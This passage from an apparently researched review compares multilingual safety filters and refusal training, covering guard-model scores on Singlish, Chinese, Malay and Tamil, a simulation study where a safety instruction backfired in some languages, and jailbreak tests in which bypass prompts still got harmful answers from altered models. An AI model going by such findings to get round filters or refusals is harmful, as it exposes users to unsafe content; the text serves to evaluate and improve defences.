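| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.64 | 0.07 |
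| Google Model Armor | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.47 |

LionGuard 2 also had the highest scores in Chinese and Malay, 0.88 and 0.78, although two tables in the paper differ on which score belongs to which language. It had an advantage on RabakBench because the same researchers built both, and both use the same categories of harm. On a general English test set from OpenAI, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for Llama Guard 3. F1 also doesn't show how often the filter blocked harmless Singlish.

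Training data mattered more than the size of the filter. When the researchers trained Llama Guard 3 on Singlish examples, its score on Singlish rose from 0.55 to 0.90, slightly above their own small classifier's. Some of that gain may have come from learning the benchmark's definitions of harm rather than Singlish itself. In a separate comparison using LionGuard 2's design, training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.80, while training on public English data alone gave 0.45. The public texts also differed from the local comments in topic and style, so language was not the only reason for the gap.

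The Tamil results complicate the case for local data. LionGuard 2's training set contains no texts purely in Tamil, so its score of 0.67 must come largely from patterns that the embeddings share across languages. A version trained only on Singlish scored 0.51 in Tamil, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples cut this to 0.23, so poor data in a language can evidently be worse than none. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model removed the toxicity or missed the context. MSafeTemp's translated data did help, but it came from a newer model and passed several automated checks.

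### Safety instructions with opposite effects

A study of simulated agents seems to contradict the evidence that protections carry over. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran 1,584 simulations, each with ten characters played by a language model. The characters lived in a residential facility where pressure from an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. In the first experiment, between none and all ten received an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, scored each group's behaviour with an index built from the share of messages of each kind:

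- index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Here z converts each share to a common scale, and a higher index is meant to indicate a less healthy group. Giving the instruction to all ten characters rather than none lowered the average index from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the instruction had the intended effect in eight, and no effect or the opposite effect in the other eight. The instruction helped in English in all three model families tested, but whether it had the opposite effect in Japanese depended on the model.

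The reversal appeared in the index but not in refusals. When the authority figure tried to enforce silence, the instruction raised the refusal rate from 52% to 74% in Japanese and from 62% to 75% in English. At an earlier turn involving forced intimacy, characters given the instruction refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. The index counts keywords, and a character who objects to a sexual demand may use the same words as one who makes it. It also counts private thoughts as a bad sign, even if the character is thinking about how to resist.

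Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were less effective because they appealed to group harmony instead of confronting the person responsible. Such appeals made up about 89% of protective speech in Japanese and 41% in English. However, the Japanese share was the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction did not cause this style. The paper also describes the instruction as English in every condition in one passage and as translated in another, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested an English instruction applied to Japanese conversations or two different wordings.

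This setting only loosely resembles a chatbot, because no user asked for dangerous information and the characters responded mostly to one another. The closest counterpart in a product is the system prompt, which reduced harmful answers in Anthropic's tests, though the company published no results by language. Fukui's findings are a good reason to test such prompts separately in each language, but they are weak evidence about refusals trained into a model and no evidence about guard models.

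### Costs and languages left out

Altering a model's weights along a safety direction takes almost no computing, but only someone with access to the weights can do it. Self-distillation needs more computing and a model that already refuses reliably in English. Neither method covers languages that the model can barely write, as Qwen3's Swahili answers show. Neither study tested languages with as little data as Bashkir, for which Ivanova found the refusal direction almost unrelated to the English one in the main comparison.

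Relying on English also limits which harms a model can learn to recognise. If a local slur loses its force in the English version, the teacher copy in self-distillation may not refuse it. Local data can fill that gap, but someone has to collect and check it. Tan and colleagues had forum comments and native speakers to draw on but still lacked good Tamil examples. Their filter also depends on OpenAI's embeddings, so the team may have to retrain and retest it whenever OpenAI changes them. MSafeTemp covers many more languages through automation, but native or fluent speakers checked samples in only 11.

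### Resistance to bypasses

The main tests of these defences used plain requests, readable bypass prompts or text with random typing errors. None used machine-found adversarial strings outside English. The typing-error test covered only Singlish, where the errors lowered LionGuard 2's F1 from 0.87 to 0.86. Random errors are much easier to withstand than a string chosen to make a filter fail. Native speakers also wrote 391 difficult cases for LionGuard 2, which did better than the other filters in Chinese and Malay but only moderately well in Tamil.

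A model that refuses plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to bypass prompts. After Abu Shairah and colleagues altered Qwen2.5 7B, it refused every plain harmful request in English, but readable bypass prompts from the WildJailbreak collection still succeeded 36.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. They did not repeat that test in Arabic. The newer Apertus model, before any MSafeTemp training, gave harmful answers to 1.9% of translated requests, but to 24.6% when the requests were placed inside bypass wrappers.

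If strings and defences act on the same refusal scale, a stronger defence should make it harder for a string to bypass refusal in every language. It would also make transfer easier to measure, because a string can raise a failure rate only a little when that rate is already high, as Llama 3's was in Swahili before self-distillation.
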